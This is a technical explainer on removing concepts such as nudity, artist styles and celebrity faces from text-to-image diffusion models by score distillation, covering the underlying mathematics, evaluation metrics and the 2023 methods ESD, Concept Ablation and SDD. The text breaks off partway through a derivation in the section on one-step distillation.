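# Score distillation for removing concepts from text-to-image diffusion models

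## What a diffusion model learns, and what it would mean to remove a concept

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture matching a written prompt. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are well-known examples. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned images from the web, and the finished models can draw things that some people don't want them to draw, such as a living person's face, a working artist's style, or nudity. Removing one such concept from a finished model while leaving the rest intact is called concept erasure, or machine unlearning.

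One family of methods works on the model's scores. A score is the direction from a noisy image toward more probable ones, and a diffusion model in effect computes scores. In score distillation, a student model learns to match the scores of a teacher model. To remove a concept, engineers train the student to match the teacher's scores for the concepts worth keeping (the retained concepts). For the unwanted concept (the forget concept), the student instead learns the teacher's score for something harmless (the replacement concept). *Score Forgetting Distillation* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) builds a complete method on this swap. Whether the swap removes anything depends on what a score contains and what counts as removal.

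### Noise, scores and the clean image

Training begins by spoiling images. Take an image x from the training set, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix them:

z = a·x + σ·ε

The numbers a and σ set how much of the image remains and how much noise is added. They follow a schedule that runs from almost no noise to almost pure noise. The network receives z and the noise level, and is trained to predict ε, the added noise. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and ε.

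The network cannot predict the noise exactly, because many different images, each with different noise, could have produced the same z. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average noise over all these possibilities, so a perfectly trained network outputs E[ε | z], the expected noise given z.

That average has a close tie to probability. Write p(z) for the density of noised images at one noise level. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p(z). Zhou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models*, derive the link in a few lines. The density p(z) is a blend of Gaussian bumps, one centred on a·x for each possible clean image x. The log-gradient of a single bump is −(z − a·x)/σ². Averaging these gradients over the clean images that could have led to z, each weighted by its probability given z, yields

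score(z) = (a·E[x | z] − z) / σ²

This is Tweedie's formula. Rearranging it gives the estimate of the clean image, E[x | z] = (z + σ²·score)/a. Since z = a·x + σ·ε, the noise prediction equals −σ times the score, so we can compute any two of these three quantities from the other one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a geometric description in which, with a = 1, a single uphill step of size σ² on the log-density lands on the average clean image. At high noise, this average is a blur of everything the image might be, which is why ordinary sampling takes many small steps, removing a little noise at each.

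In a one-dimensional example, each "image" is a single number. The replacement concept is N(0,1), a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1, and the forget concept is N(4,1), the same curve centred on 4. Both a and σ are 1.

| | Replacement concept | Forget concept |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images x | N(0,1) | N(4,1) |
| Noised images z | N(0,2) | N(4,2) |
| Score | −z/2 | −(z−4)/2 |
| Noise prediction | z/2 | (z−4)/2 |
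| Estimate of the clean image | z/2 | z/2 + 2 |

The two scores differ by 2 at every z. At z = 2, halfway between the centres, the replacement score is −1, which moves the sample left, and the forget score is +1, which moves it right. This constant gap is the only difference between the two concepts at this noise level, so a student that closes it has the same score for both concepts there.

With a = 1, the gap between the scores is 4/(1+σ²), so it falls from nearly 4 at σ = 0.1 to 0.4 at σ = 3. The gap between the noise predictions is about 0.4 at σ = 0.1, peaks at 2 when σ = 1, and falls to 1.2 at σ = 3. The choice of target therefore matters in practice, even though the two are equivalent up to scale. Training a student to match scores puts the most weight on low noise, while training it to match noise predictions puts the most weight on intermediate noise. Zhou and colleagues note more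 generally that the various training targets share the same ideal solution but differ in how heavily they weight each noise level.

### Prompts, guidance and velocity

To follow a prompt c, the network takes c as an extra input and learns the score of p(z | c), the density of noised images that carry that caption. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, added a trick that nearly every later model uses. During training they blank out the prompt at random some of the time. The same network then also learns the unconditional score, its answer to an empty prompt. At sampling time they combine the two:

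guided score = unconditional + ω·(prompted − unconditional)

Ho and Salimans write the same formula with w = ω − 1. At ω = 1, it gives the plain prompted score. Larger values of ω amplify the prompt's contribution, which makes images sharper and more faithful to the prompt but less varied.

Suppose the toy training data hold the two concepts in equal numbers. At z = 2 the unconditional score is 0, since the pulls from left and right cancel, and the forget score is 1. With ω = 3 the guided score is 3, which moves the estimate of the clean image from 3 to 5, past the concept's centre at 4. This matters for erasure because guidance also multiplies any small difference that training leaves between the student's score for the forget prompt and its unconditional score. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses ω = 7 to match common practice with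 Stable Diffusion, and sampling at that value multiplies the difference by seven.

Guidance does not sample from the sharpened distribution p(x|c)^ω · p(x)^(1−ω), though people often describe it that way. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, prove that neither of the standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM, produces that distribution when combined with guidance. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that this is because adding noise to two densities and then multiplying them gives a different result from multiplying them first and then adding noise. A student that learns from a teacher's guided scores therefore has no simple distribution as its target, even though each individual score is well defined.

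Newer models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, use flow matching and predict a velocity instead of the noise. In the usual version, a = 1 − t and σ = t, so z moves in a straight line from image to noise as t goes from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the average of ε − x, noise minus image. The clean-image estimate is then z − t·v, and the score is −(z + (1−t)·v)/t. Halving every z in the toy example gives exactly the flow-matching case t = 1/2. The midpoint moves from z = 2 to z = 1, where the velocity is −4 for the forget concept and 0 for the replacement, and the clean-image estimates are still 3 and 1. Zhou and colleagues use these conversions to apply score distillation to flow-matching models without altering the teacher.

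### Two demands and three standards

To remove a concept, the student must forget it while retaining others. Chen and colleagues write these two requirements as equations between distributions. The student's outputs for the forget prompt should match the original data distribution for the replacement, and its outputs for any retained prompt should match the original data distribution for that prompt. In one of their examples, the forget concept is "Brad Pitt" and the replacement is "a middle aged man". In the toy example, the student should end up generating samples from N(0,1) for both prompts.

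*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) states the demands more loosely. For a forget prompt, the new model must not produce any image that the old model could have made. For every other prompt, the new model's images must be among those the old model could have made or, in a relaxed version, similar enough to them. The forgetting condition doesn't specify what should appear instead. Taken literally, it also can't be met in the toy example, because both bell curves spread over the whole line and so share every possible output. The condition is workable only with a detector and a threshold.

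It is hard to make a model forget one concept while retaining the others, though either is trivial alone, since ruining the model achieves the first and leaving it untouched achieves the second. Retention is hardest for concepts similar to the target. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that the more closely a retained concept's text embedding resembled that of the erased concept, the worse the model kept it.

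There remains the matter of when to declare success, and here the literature mixes three standards that come apart under inspection.

The strictest-sounding definition requires the model to behave as if it had been retrained from scratch without the offending data. This is appealing because data that never entered training cannot have influenced the parameters. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers commonly call retraining from scratch the "gold standard", and deliberately keeps the quotation marks. Chen and colleagues distinguish exact unlearning, which matches the retrained model in both weights and outputs, from approximate unlearning, which only brings the output distributions close to those of the retrained model.

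Almost nobody has the computing power to make this comparison for large models. Lee and colleagues put retraining Stable Diffusion version 2 at about 150,000 GPU-hours, or 17 years on a single GPU, and each new removal request would mean retraining again. The engineer also needs the original training data and has to decide what to delete from it. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show why that decision is difficult. Deleting every copyrighted picture would still leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes, but deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would badly damage the model. Retraining is feasible on small datasets, and Chen and colleagues report retrained models for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of small labelled photographs.

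Retraining also doesn't settle what the forget prompt should produce. With N(4,1) gone from the data, nothing in training determines the model's response to that prompt, so it need not be N(0,1). Chen and colleagues say they aim to match a retrained model, but the target in their equations is a replacement that the engineer picks. That target is arguably more useful, because someone has chosen it.

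Another standard is that the model never outputs the concept, no matter what anyone does with the model. This is probably what a regulator or a victim has in mind. Retraining without examples of the concept does not guarantee this, because generative models recombine what they have learned. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image model that can generate Mickey Mouse even though its training data contained no copyrighted pictures of him, only personal photographs in which the character happened to appear. Sampling cannot prove that the model meets this standard either. If an evaluator draws 1,000 independent images and sees the concept in none of them, the true rate could still be around 0.3 percent, which is up to 3,000 images a day for a model that generates a million. That estimate also covers only the prompts and settings the evaluator tried.

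The weakest standard, and the one most experiments test, is that the concept does not appear for ordinary prompts. Bogen and colleagues call work toward goals of this kind output suppression and distinguish it from removal, because the information may remain in the parameters and may still surface in outputs. Later experiments test whether an erased model has lost a concept or merely avoids generating it. Suppression may be enough for a company that runs its own model behind a website, but it provides much less assurance for a model that anyone can download and modify.

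### How experiments measure success

Unlearning accuracy, the usual measure of forgetting, is the share of images generated for the forget concept that a classifier does not recognise as that concept. Lee and colleagues also report retention accuracy, the share of images generated for retained concepts that the classifier recognises as those concepts. They report it separately for concepts of the same kind as the target (other styles, if the target was a style) and concepts of a different kind. They use classifiers from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark covering 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object.

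High unlearning accuracy is easy to overinterpret. Suppose a classifier in the toy example labels anything above 2 as the forget concept. A student that has switched perfectly to N(0,1) scores 97.7 percent, because 2.3 percent of harmless samples land above 2 by chance, while a broken student that always outputs −100 scores 100 percent. The retrained models of Chen and colleagues reach 98.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 97.54 percent on STL-10, so falling a point or two short of 100 isn't evidence of incomplete forgetting, and a method with higher unlearning accuracy than the retrained model hasn't necessarily forgotten more thoroughly.

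For image quality, most papers report the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The experimenter passes two sets of images through Inception, an image-recognition network, summarises each set of features by its mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower score is better, but scores computed with different reference sets measure different things and can't be used interchangeably. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) measures realism by comparing the erased model's images with real photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned pictures. *TRCE* (2025) measures how far the model has drifted by comparing the erased model's images with the original model's.

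Fréchet distance also compares only means and covariances, so it can miss large differences between distributions. In one dimension, a student that produced only −1 and +1, half the time each, would have mean 0 and variance 1, so its Fréchet distance from N(0,1) would be zero. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted noise until its Inception mean and covariance matched those of ImageNet photographs. The result looked like static but had an FID of 24.7, better than the 58.6 of a held-out set of real photographs. Inception's features also match human judgements of modern generators poorly, according to work summarised in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026).

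This matters for erasure methods whose student is a one-step generator, a network that produces an image in a single pass. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* reports an FID of 3.85 for the one-step generator Improved MeanFlow, against 20.14 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large running 25 steps. But the one-step images had visible distortions, while Stable Diffusion's were coherent and did better on a score trained to predict human preference. Part of the FID gap arises because Improved MeanFlow was trained on ImageNet, which was also the reference dataset. A low FID for a one-step student is therefore some evidence that it has kept its abilities, but less than it appears.

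The CLIP score measures whether images still fit their prompts. CLIP is a pair of networks that map images and text into a shared space, and the score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's. It measures reasonably well whether the right things are present, but poorly how they go together. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP could distinguish a correct caption from one with the attributes swapped, such as "orange square and blue triangle" from "blue square and orange triangle". Its accuracy was 50 to 56 percent, close to chance. An erasure method could therefore damage a model's ability to match colours to objects while leaving the CLIP score almost unchanged.

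To test whether a model still produces nudity, experimenters generate images from I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. They then run NudeNet, a detector that draws boxes around body parts and gives each box a confidence score. Both the choice of prompts and the use of the detector need care. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) found I2P insufficiently explicit and used a more explicit prompt set for its main tests. It also counts a prompt as unsafe if the detector flags any of five images, since a determined user will try more than once. If each image independently has a 5 percent chance of being flagged, the chance that at least one of five is flagged is 23 percent.

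Papers set very different thresholds for the detector. Ziv and Sharif use 0.2, *TRCE* uses 0.45, *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses 0.45 for one model and 0.6 for another to match earlier papers, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because lower settings raise too many false alarms. This makes flag rates from different papers hard to compare. Ziv and Sharif are fairly comfortable with NudeNet, citing its agreement with human annotators. Liu and colleagues are warier of detectors in general. They count unreliable metrics among the field's main problems and argue that the accuracy of existing detectors limits how far anyone can trust evaluations that use them.

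Measured nudity removal also depends on which body parts are counted. *ScaleErasure* (2026) breaks down I2P detections by body part, using the same detector but an image generator that is not a diffusion model. Of 1,042 detections before erasure, 485 were armpits and 195 were bellies. UCE, a method that edits a model's text-handling weights directly, cut the total to 646. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) counts only four explicit classes, exposed breasts and genitalia of either sex. In the *ScaleErasure* data, detections in those four classes rose from 314 to 338 after UCE, so the whole reduction came from the other categories, mostly armpits.

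For famous faces, experimenters use celebrity detectors, such as the open-source GCD that Liu and colleagues list. These detectors recognize only the people they were trained on, so they don't help when a private individual wants their likeness removed. As with unlearning accuracy, a smeared face or a picture with no face can pass as successful forgetting unless the experimenter counts those cases separately.

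## 2023: fine-tuning a model toward its own scores for other prompts

A trained text-to-image model computes a score for any prompt, including prompts that leave the unwanted concept out. In 2023 three research groups used this fact to remove concepts without new photographs or the original training data. They fine-tuned the model so that its scores for the forget prompt moved toward scores it could already compute for something else. All three losses have the same basic form:

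loss = E‖ε_θ(z, c_f) − target‖²

Here ε_θ is the student's noise prediction, z is a noisy image and c_f is the forget prompt. In each method the student starts as a copy of the original model, and the methods differ mainly in the target. Because a noise prediction is the score times −σ, any sum or difference of scores corresponds to the same sum or difference of noise predictions.

### Away from the concept

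The target in Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) points away from the forget concept and toward nothing in particular. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted images to become less likely the more they resemble the concept, and wrote this as

new p(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c_f | x)^η

where p(c_f | x) is the probability, according to the original model, that image x fits the forget prompt, and η sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, p(c_f | x) is proportional to p(x | c_f)/p(x). Taking gradients of the logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

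target score = s(z) − η·(s(z, c_f) − s(z))

Here s(z) is the unconditional score and s(z, c_f) is the score for the forget prompt. The difference in brackets is the concept direction. ESD subtracts this difference instead of amplifying it as classifier-free guidance does. ESD trains the subtraction into the weights, whereas earlier tools such as Safe Latent Diffusion subtracted a similar term during sampling, which anyone running the model on their own computer could switch off.

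In each training step, the student starts from random noise and partly denoises it under the forget prompt to produce z. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, then makes two noise predictions for z, one with the forget prompt and one with an empty prompt. The formula combines them into a target, and the student takes one gradient step toward it. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 steps with one image each and supplied only the name of the concept. ESD has no retain loss, so nothing in the training penalizes damage to other concepts.

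Choosing which weights to fine-tune limits the damage to some extent. The ESD-x variant fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network, while ESD-u fine-tunes the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x mostly affected prompts that named him, but ESD-u also removed features from other painters' styles. They wanted this wider effect for nudity, because many I2P prompts produce nudity without mentioning it.

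On the 4,703 I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and ESD-u cut that to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had trained from scratch on filtered data, still produced 417. For artistic styles, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image came from a given artist. Ratings averaged 3.85 for the artists' real work, 3.21 for imitations by the original model, and 1.12 for imitations by ESD-x.

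Whole classes of object were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten classes one at a time. The share of images that a classifier recognized as the erased class fell from 78.2 to 12.6 percent on average, but recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. Erasing "French horn" worked almost perfectly, but recognition of the other classes fell to 49.4 percent. Erasing "church" only lowered its recognition from 73.8 to 54.2 percent, and in some cases the model left out the crosses but still drew the church. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity that ESD-u removed from 83 to 92 percent, but the drop in classification accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7 to 34 percent.

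### Toward a replacement concept

ESD leaves open what the model should draw instead. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, made the user decide. In their method, Concept Ablation, the user names a replacement concept that is broader than the forget concept or similar to it, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat" or "painting" for "Van Gogh painting". The aim is to minimize

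KL( p(z₀…z_T | c_r) ‖ p_θ(z₀…z_T | c_f) )

where c_r is the replacement prompt and z₀…z_T is the whole sequence of images from pure noise to finished picture. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the second distribution fits samples from the first.

An appendix in the extended version of *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) reduces this to a squared error. The divergence between two sequences is a sum over denoising steps. Each step draws from a Gaussian with fixed variance, whose mean is a linear function of the noise prediction. The divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is proportional to the squared distance between their means. Matching the distributions therefore means matching the noise predictions at every step.

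Strictly, the derivation calls for a frozen teacher and for noisy images taken from that teacher's own denoising runs. Kumari and colleagues economized on both. They generated 1,000 pictures of the replacement concept in advance and added noise to them to get z, and they took the replacement prediction from the student itself:

loss = E[ w·‖sg(ε_θ(z, c_r)) − ε_θ(z, c_f)‖² ]

The weight w depends on the noise level. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the replacement prediction as fixed and adjusts only the forget prediction to match it. This saves memory, but it assumes that the student's output for "cat" barely changes while training alters its output for "Grumpy Cat". Because the two prompts share a word, Kumari and colleagues added a retain loss when they erased Grumpy Cat. This is the ordinary diffusion training loss on the replacement pictures, and it protects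 only the replacement concept.

ChatGPT wrote 200 captions containing the word "cat", and the researchers replaced it with "Grumpy Cat" to make the matching forget prompts. They also tried a simpler variant, in which they captioned a picture of an ordinary cat "Grumpy Cat" and trained the student to predict the noise they had added to it. Both variants have the same ideal solution, because the best guess at the added noise is its average over cat pictures, and the student's "cat" prediction already estimates that average. Using the average directly gives a steadier training signal, which is probably why the version with the student's own prediction converged faster. That version needed about 100 training steps for most concepts, and the whole procedure took around five minutes.

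Kumari and colleagues compared fine-tuning the cross-attention layers, the text embedding alone, and the full network. Changing only the embedding erased the concept about as well as changing the cross-attention layers, but a user could get around the erasure by misspelling the name, as in "Van Gough" or "Nemoo".

The method's clearest success was with memorized images. For eight captions, Stable Diffusion produced near-copies of a training picture 60.1 percent of the time on average. Full fine-tuning toward paraphrased captions reduced the rate to 0.3 percent. General image quality changed little, with mean FID on COCO captions rising from 16.35 to 16.99. The method can also target a combination of concepts. The researchers removed "kids with guns" by fine-tuning the model toward "kids", with extra retain losses for pictures of kids and of guns.

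The results depended on which pictures were noised for training. The method uses pictures of the replacement, so it never corrects the student on a picture that already looks like a Van Gogh. After the researchers erased his style, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced the famous painting. When they trained on pictures of the forget concept instead, the model stopped producing the famous paintings too. That version did slightly better on styles in general and slightly worse on characters and objects.

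Kumari and colleagues also warned that anyone with the weights could put an erased concept back. But Gandikota and colleagues had presented ESD as impossible to circumvent, even for a user with the weights. Fine-tuning experiments from late 2024 onward support the warning.

### Toward the empty prompt

A replacement for Grumpy Cat is easy to find, but it is less obvious what should replace violence or nudity. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, avoided the choice. Their method, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), pushes the forget prompt toward the student's own unconditional score:

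loss = ‖ε_θ(z, c_f) − sg(ε_θ(z, ∅))‖²

where ∅ is the empty prompt. If this loss reaches zero, typing the concept's name has the same effect as typing nothing. That remains true under guidance, because there is no difference left to amplify.

The student is its own teacher here, so the target can drift during training, a weakness that Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information*. A second network has a different job. It is a moving average of the student, updated after every step:

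θ_avg ← 0.999·θ_avg + 0.001·θ

Kim and colleagues call this average the teacher, although it supplies the training images and not the target scores. It generates each noisy image z under the forget prompt, with guidance. Because it lags behind the student, it keeps supplying examples of the concept to correct after the student has largely stopped producing them. At the end of training, usually after 1,500 steps, the average becomes the finished model. SDD changes only the cross-attention layers and has no retain loss.

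Averaging also protects image quality. In one run, Kim and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style and then prompted for his sunflowers. The student's images drifted toward photographs, while the averaged model still produced paintings of sunflowers in a different style. When training went on too long, the student's output could collapse into geometric patterns or plain backgrounds, which was much less of a problem for the averaged model.

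The nudity-removal test used 5,000 images generated from prompts of the form "Japan body", with the names of 50 countries. NudeNet flagged 74.18 percent of the original model's images and 1.68 percent of SDD's. For ESD at η = 3, it flagged 14.32 percent when the cross-attention layers were fine-tuned (ESD-x) and 43.30 percent when the other layers were (ESD-u). The ESD-u figure should be treated with caution, because the same group's 2024 follow-up used the same kind of prompts and reported 4.44 percent for ESD-u, although its figures for the original model and ESD-x matched the 2023 ones. SDD scored 2.78 percent in the later paper, so its advantage over ESD-u shrinks from a factor of about 26 to less than 2.

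SDD's lead was clearer when Kim and colleagues removed 20 harmful concepts at once. They generated each training image from one concept and put all 20 names into the forget prompt. On the same body prompts, NudeNet flagged 12.62 percent of images for SDD and 47.38 percent for ESD-x. They say this is because ESD's concept directions can partly cancel when one prompt combines many concepts, while SDD's unconditional target stays the same for any number of concepts.

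The follow-up, *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024), keeps the SDD loss but replaces the concept's name with an artificial word learned from human feedback. A word like "nudity" may not match what people object to, so the researchers asked people to judge generated images and trained a small network to predict those judgments. They then learned the artificial word, a vector in the model's text input, that best reproduced the 50 highest-scoring images. SDD uses this vector both to generate the training images and as the forget prompt. For nudity, five people gave 650 responses within three hours.

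With the learned word, the share of images NudeNet flagged fell from 2.78 to 0.28 percent for SDD and from 4.44 to 0.80 percent for ESD-u, so the benefit isn't specific to SDD. When the forget prompt was Van Gogh's name, a classifier still identified his style in 20.6 percent of SDD's images. Although every prompt asked for a painting, 25.5 percent of the images looked like photographs, compared with 2.9 percent for the original model. An unconditional score averages over everything in the training data, including photographs, so pushing the score for "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" toward it can remove the qualities of a painting along with his style. The learned word lowered the share of images in Van Gogh's style to 9.5 percent and the share that looked like photographs to 5.1 percent, presumably because it captured more of what is peculiar to Van Gogh and less of what he shares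 with other painters.

### The three targets in numbers

The toy example from the previous section, where the replacement is N(0,1), the forget concept is N(4,1) and a = σ = 1, shows how the targets differ. For a noisy image at z = 4, the centre of the forget concept, the forget score is 0, so the original model leaves the sample where it is. The replacement score is −2, which pushes the sample to the left.

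The unconditional score is the average of these two, weighted by the probability that each concept produced this z. If the two concepts are equally common in the training data, the forget concept is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the replacement to have produced z = 4. The replacement's score therefore gets less than 2 percent of the weight, and the unconditional score is only −0.04. ESD's target at η = 1 is twice the unconditional score minus the forget score, or −0.07.

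If the forget concept makes up 1 percent of the data, the odds in its favour drop from 55:1 to about 0.55:1. The replacement then gets 64 percent of the weight, the unconditional score becomes −1.29, and ESD's target becomes −2.58, which is stronger than the replacement score.

The table also shows how many samples are above 2, the same threshold as before, when a deterministic sampler follows each target from nearly pure noise to a clean image.

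| Target | Score at z = 4, concepts equally common | Score at z = 4, forget concept 1% of data | Samples above 2, equally common | Samples above 2, forget concept 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement (Concept Ablation) | −2 | −2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Unconditional (SDD, if its target does not drift) | −0.04 | −1.29 | 50% | 3.2% |
| ESD, η = 1 | −0.07 | −2.58 | about 19% | almost 0 |

The unconditional target still contains the forget concept because the original training data contained it. A student that matches this target perfectly produces the same outputs for the forget prompt as for an empty prompt, so it generates the concept as often as the concept occurred in the data. That is close to never for one actor's face among billions of web pictures, but it could be quite often for people or cars.

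ESD and SDD add to the difficulty by drawing z under the forget prompt. These samples tend to fall where the forget concept dominates and the unconditional score hardly differs from the forget score. With equally common concepts, the gap between the two scores at z = 4 is about 0.12 at σ = 3 but only 0.001 at σ = 0.1. Once an image clearly shows the concept, the unconditional score refines it. Real images have many thousands of dimensions, so the evidence in a clear picture can outweigh even the extreme rarity of a concept. Rarity then helps mainly at high noise, while the content is still undecided. In their 2024 paper, Kim and colleagues found that the forget and unconditional noise predictions generally differed most at intermediate steps, and they concentrated training there.

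ESD's target also doesn't steer samples toward any particular concept. For equally common concepts and η = 1, the formula for the new p(x) puts nearly all the probability around −4. That is as far from the replacement as the forget concept is, but on the other side, where the original model generates almost nothing. Sampling doesn't reach that distribution, for the same reason that guidance doesn't reach its sharpened one. Instead, about 19 percent of samples stay on the forget side, while the median sample lands near −2.7, well past the replacement's centre. A larger η pushes harder in the same direction, which fits the damage Gandikota and colleagues measured at η = 10.

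### What remained unsolved

Concept Ablation erased least of the three methods on the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, although its target, the replacement, is the most dependable one in the toy example. The table shows Cheng and colleagues' results for all three methods, averaged over the removal of 50 styles and 20 objects, one at a time. The "erased" columns give unlearning accuracy and the "kept" columns give retention accuracy, both in percent.

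| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 |
| SDD | 83.8 | 75.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 | 79.7 | 85.5 |

Removing a single object with ESD left fewer than half of the images in other styles recognizable. Concept Ablation did far less harm, but more than half of the images prompted for an erased object still showed it. SDD ranked between the two on erasure and damaged other styles more than either. These results are worse than the original papers suggest.

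The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the target, because the methods also differ in their training images, their weights and the length of training. Concept Ablation trains only briefly and uses pictures of the replacement, either of which could explain its weak erasure. Still, the damage to other concepts is unsurprising, because the prompts share most of the network's weights and neither ESD nor SDD has a loss term that preserves the other concepts. Concept Ablation's retain loss covers only the replacement.

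Choosing the target also still required judgment. Kumari and colleagues found that "British shorthair cat" and "Felidae", the cat family, both worked as replacements for Grumpy Cat. This is encouraging, but it covers only one easy case. Kim and colleagues point out that a green apple can replace a red one, but nobody can say what should replace "red" in general. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed replacements can be unstable or semantically biased, and that most erasure losses don't specify which distribution the model should end up with.

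Their alternative starts from the original model's distribution for each prompt and makes an image exponentially less likely the more its CLIP similarity to the forget concept exceeds a threshold. Images below the threshold keep their relative probabilities, and nobody has to name a replacement for the concept. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and what counts as the concept depends on CLIP's similarity scores.

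All three methods of 2023 leave image generation as slow as before, because they change what the network predicts at each denoising step but not how many steps the sampler needs. Kumari and colleagues evaluated their models with 50 steps, and guidance normally requires two noise predictions per step, so one image takes about 100 predictions. ESD and SDD are also slow to train, because every training step begins by partly generating an image. Kim and colleagues put ESD's 1,000 training steps at about an hour on a single Nvidia 3090 graphics card.

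## 2022 to 2024: distilling a diffusion model into a one-step generator by matching scores

Researchers developed a remedy for slow sampling in parallel with the work on concept removal. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups used a frozen diffusion model to teach a second model that produces an image in a single pass. The first group wanted to generate 3D objects, and most of the later ones wanted faster sampling. None of them aimed to remove concepts, but Score Forgetting Distillation builds on their work.

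The methods of 2023 could compare noise predictions directly, because teacher and student were both diffusion models. A one-step generator makes no noise prediction. It takes random noise n and a prompt c and returns a finished image x = G_θ(n, c), where θ stands for its weights. Training therefore has to work through the images, in a loop:

1. The generator makes an image x.
2. The training program adds noise to it, giving z = a·x + σ·ε.
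3. The teacher computes its score at z. In every method after the first, another network computes the score of the generator's own noised images at the same z.
4. The program adjusts θ so that the generator's images move along the teacher's score, or along the difference between the two scores.

No photograph enters this loop. Everything the generator learns about real images comes from the teacher's scores.

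### DreamFusion and the missing Jacobian

In *DreamFusion*, Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022) wanted to turn text into 3D objects but had no large collection of captioned 3D models, so they used Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model. A neural radiance field and a renderer took the place of the one-step generator. The field is a small network that gives the colour and density of every point in a scene, and the renderer turns the scene into a picture from any camera angle. They rendered the scene from a random angle, added noise to the picture and used Imagen's prediction to improve the scene.

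The obvious loss is the one that trains diffusion models, ‖ε̂(z, c) − ε‖², with the network frozen and the scene free to change. By the chain rule, its gradient is a product of three factors:

(ε̂ − ε) · ∂ε̂/∂z · ∂x/∂θ

The middle factor, the network's Jacobian, describes how its prediction changes when the noisy image changes. It is expensive to compute and behaves badly at low noise, and Poole and colleagues found that this loss did not produce realistic samples. So they left the factor out:

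SDS gradient = E[ w·(ε̂(z, c) − ε) · ∂x/∂θ ]

They called the method Score Distillation Sampling (SDS) and proved that, even with the omission, the result is the gradient of a KL divergence. Adding noise to one image gives a Gaussian distribution of fixed width around it, and SDS moves this Gaussian to where the teacher's noised density is high. The ε in the formula averages to zero, so subtracting it makes the updates steadier without changing their average.

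SDS does not keep its outputs varied. In the toy example with a = σ = 1, let the teacher's distribution be N(0,1). After noise is added, its score is −z/2, which averages to −x/2 over the noise added to an image x. SDS therefore moves every image to 0, whereas a generator that matched the teacher would produce outputs with variance 1. In practice, SDS also needed a guidance weight of about 100, and the objects it produced tended to be oversaturated, too smooth and similar to one another.

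### The fake score network and the KL gradient

*ProlificDreamer* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) traced these faults to the single bump and the extreme guidance. It treats the scene as a random variable and matches the whole distribution of rendered images to the teacher's. This requires a second score, that of the rendered images, which a fake score network estimates by learning to remove noise from them. The network's prediction replaces ε in the SDS formula. This method is called variational score distillation (VSD), and SDS is the special case in which the scene's distribution is a single point.

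Wang and colleagues compared the two methods by optimising 2D images directly, which avoided the complications of 3D. VSD produced realistic images at a guidance weight of 7.5, while SDS failed at both low and high weights. But VSD still optimised each 3D scene separately, which took hours.

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Diff-Instruct*, applied the idea to a reusable generator. Write q for the density of the generator's noised images and p for that of the teacher's. Diff-Instruct minimizes the KL divergence between them, added up over noise levels:

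D = ∫ w(t)·KL(q_t ‖ p_t) dt

where t indexes the noise level. Its gradient is

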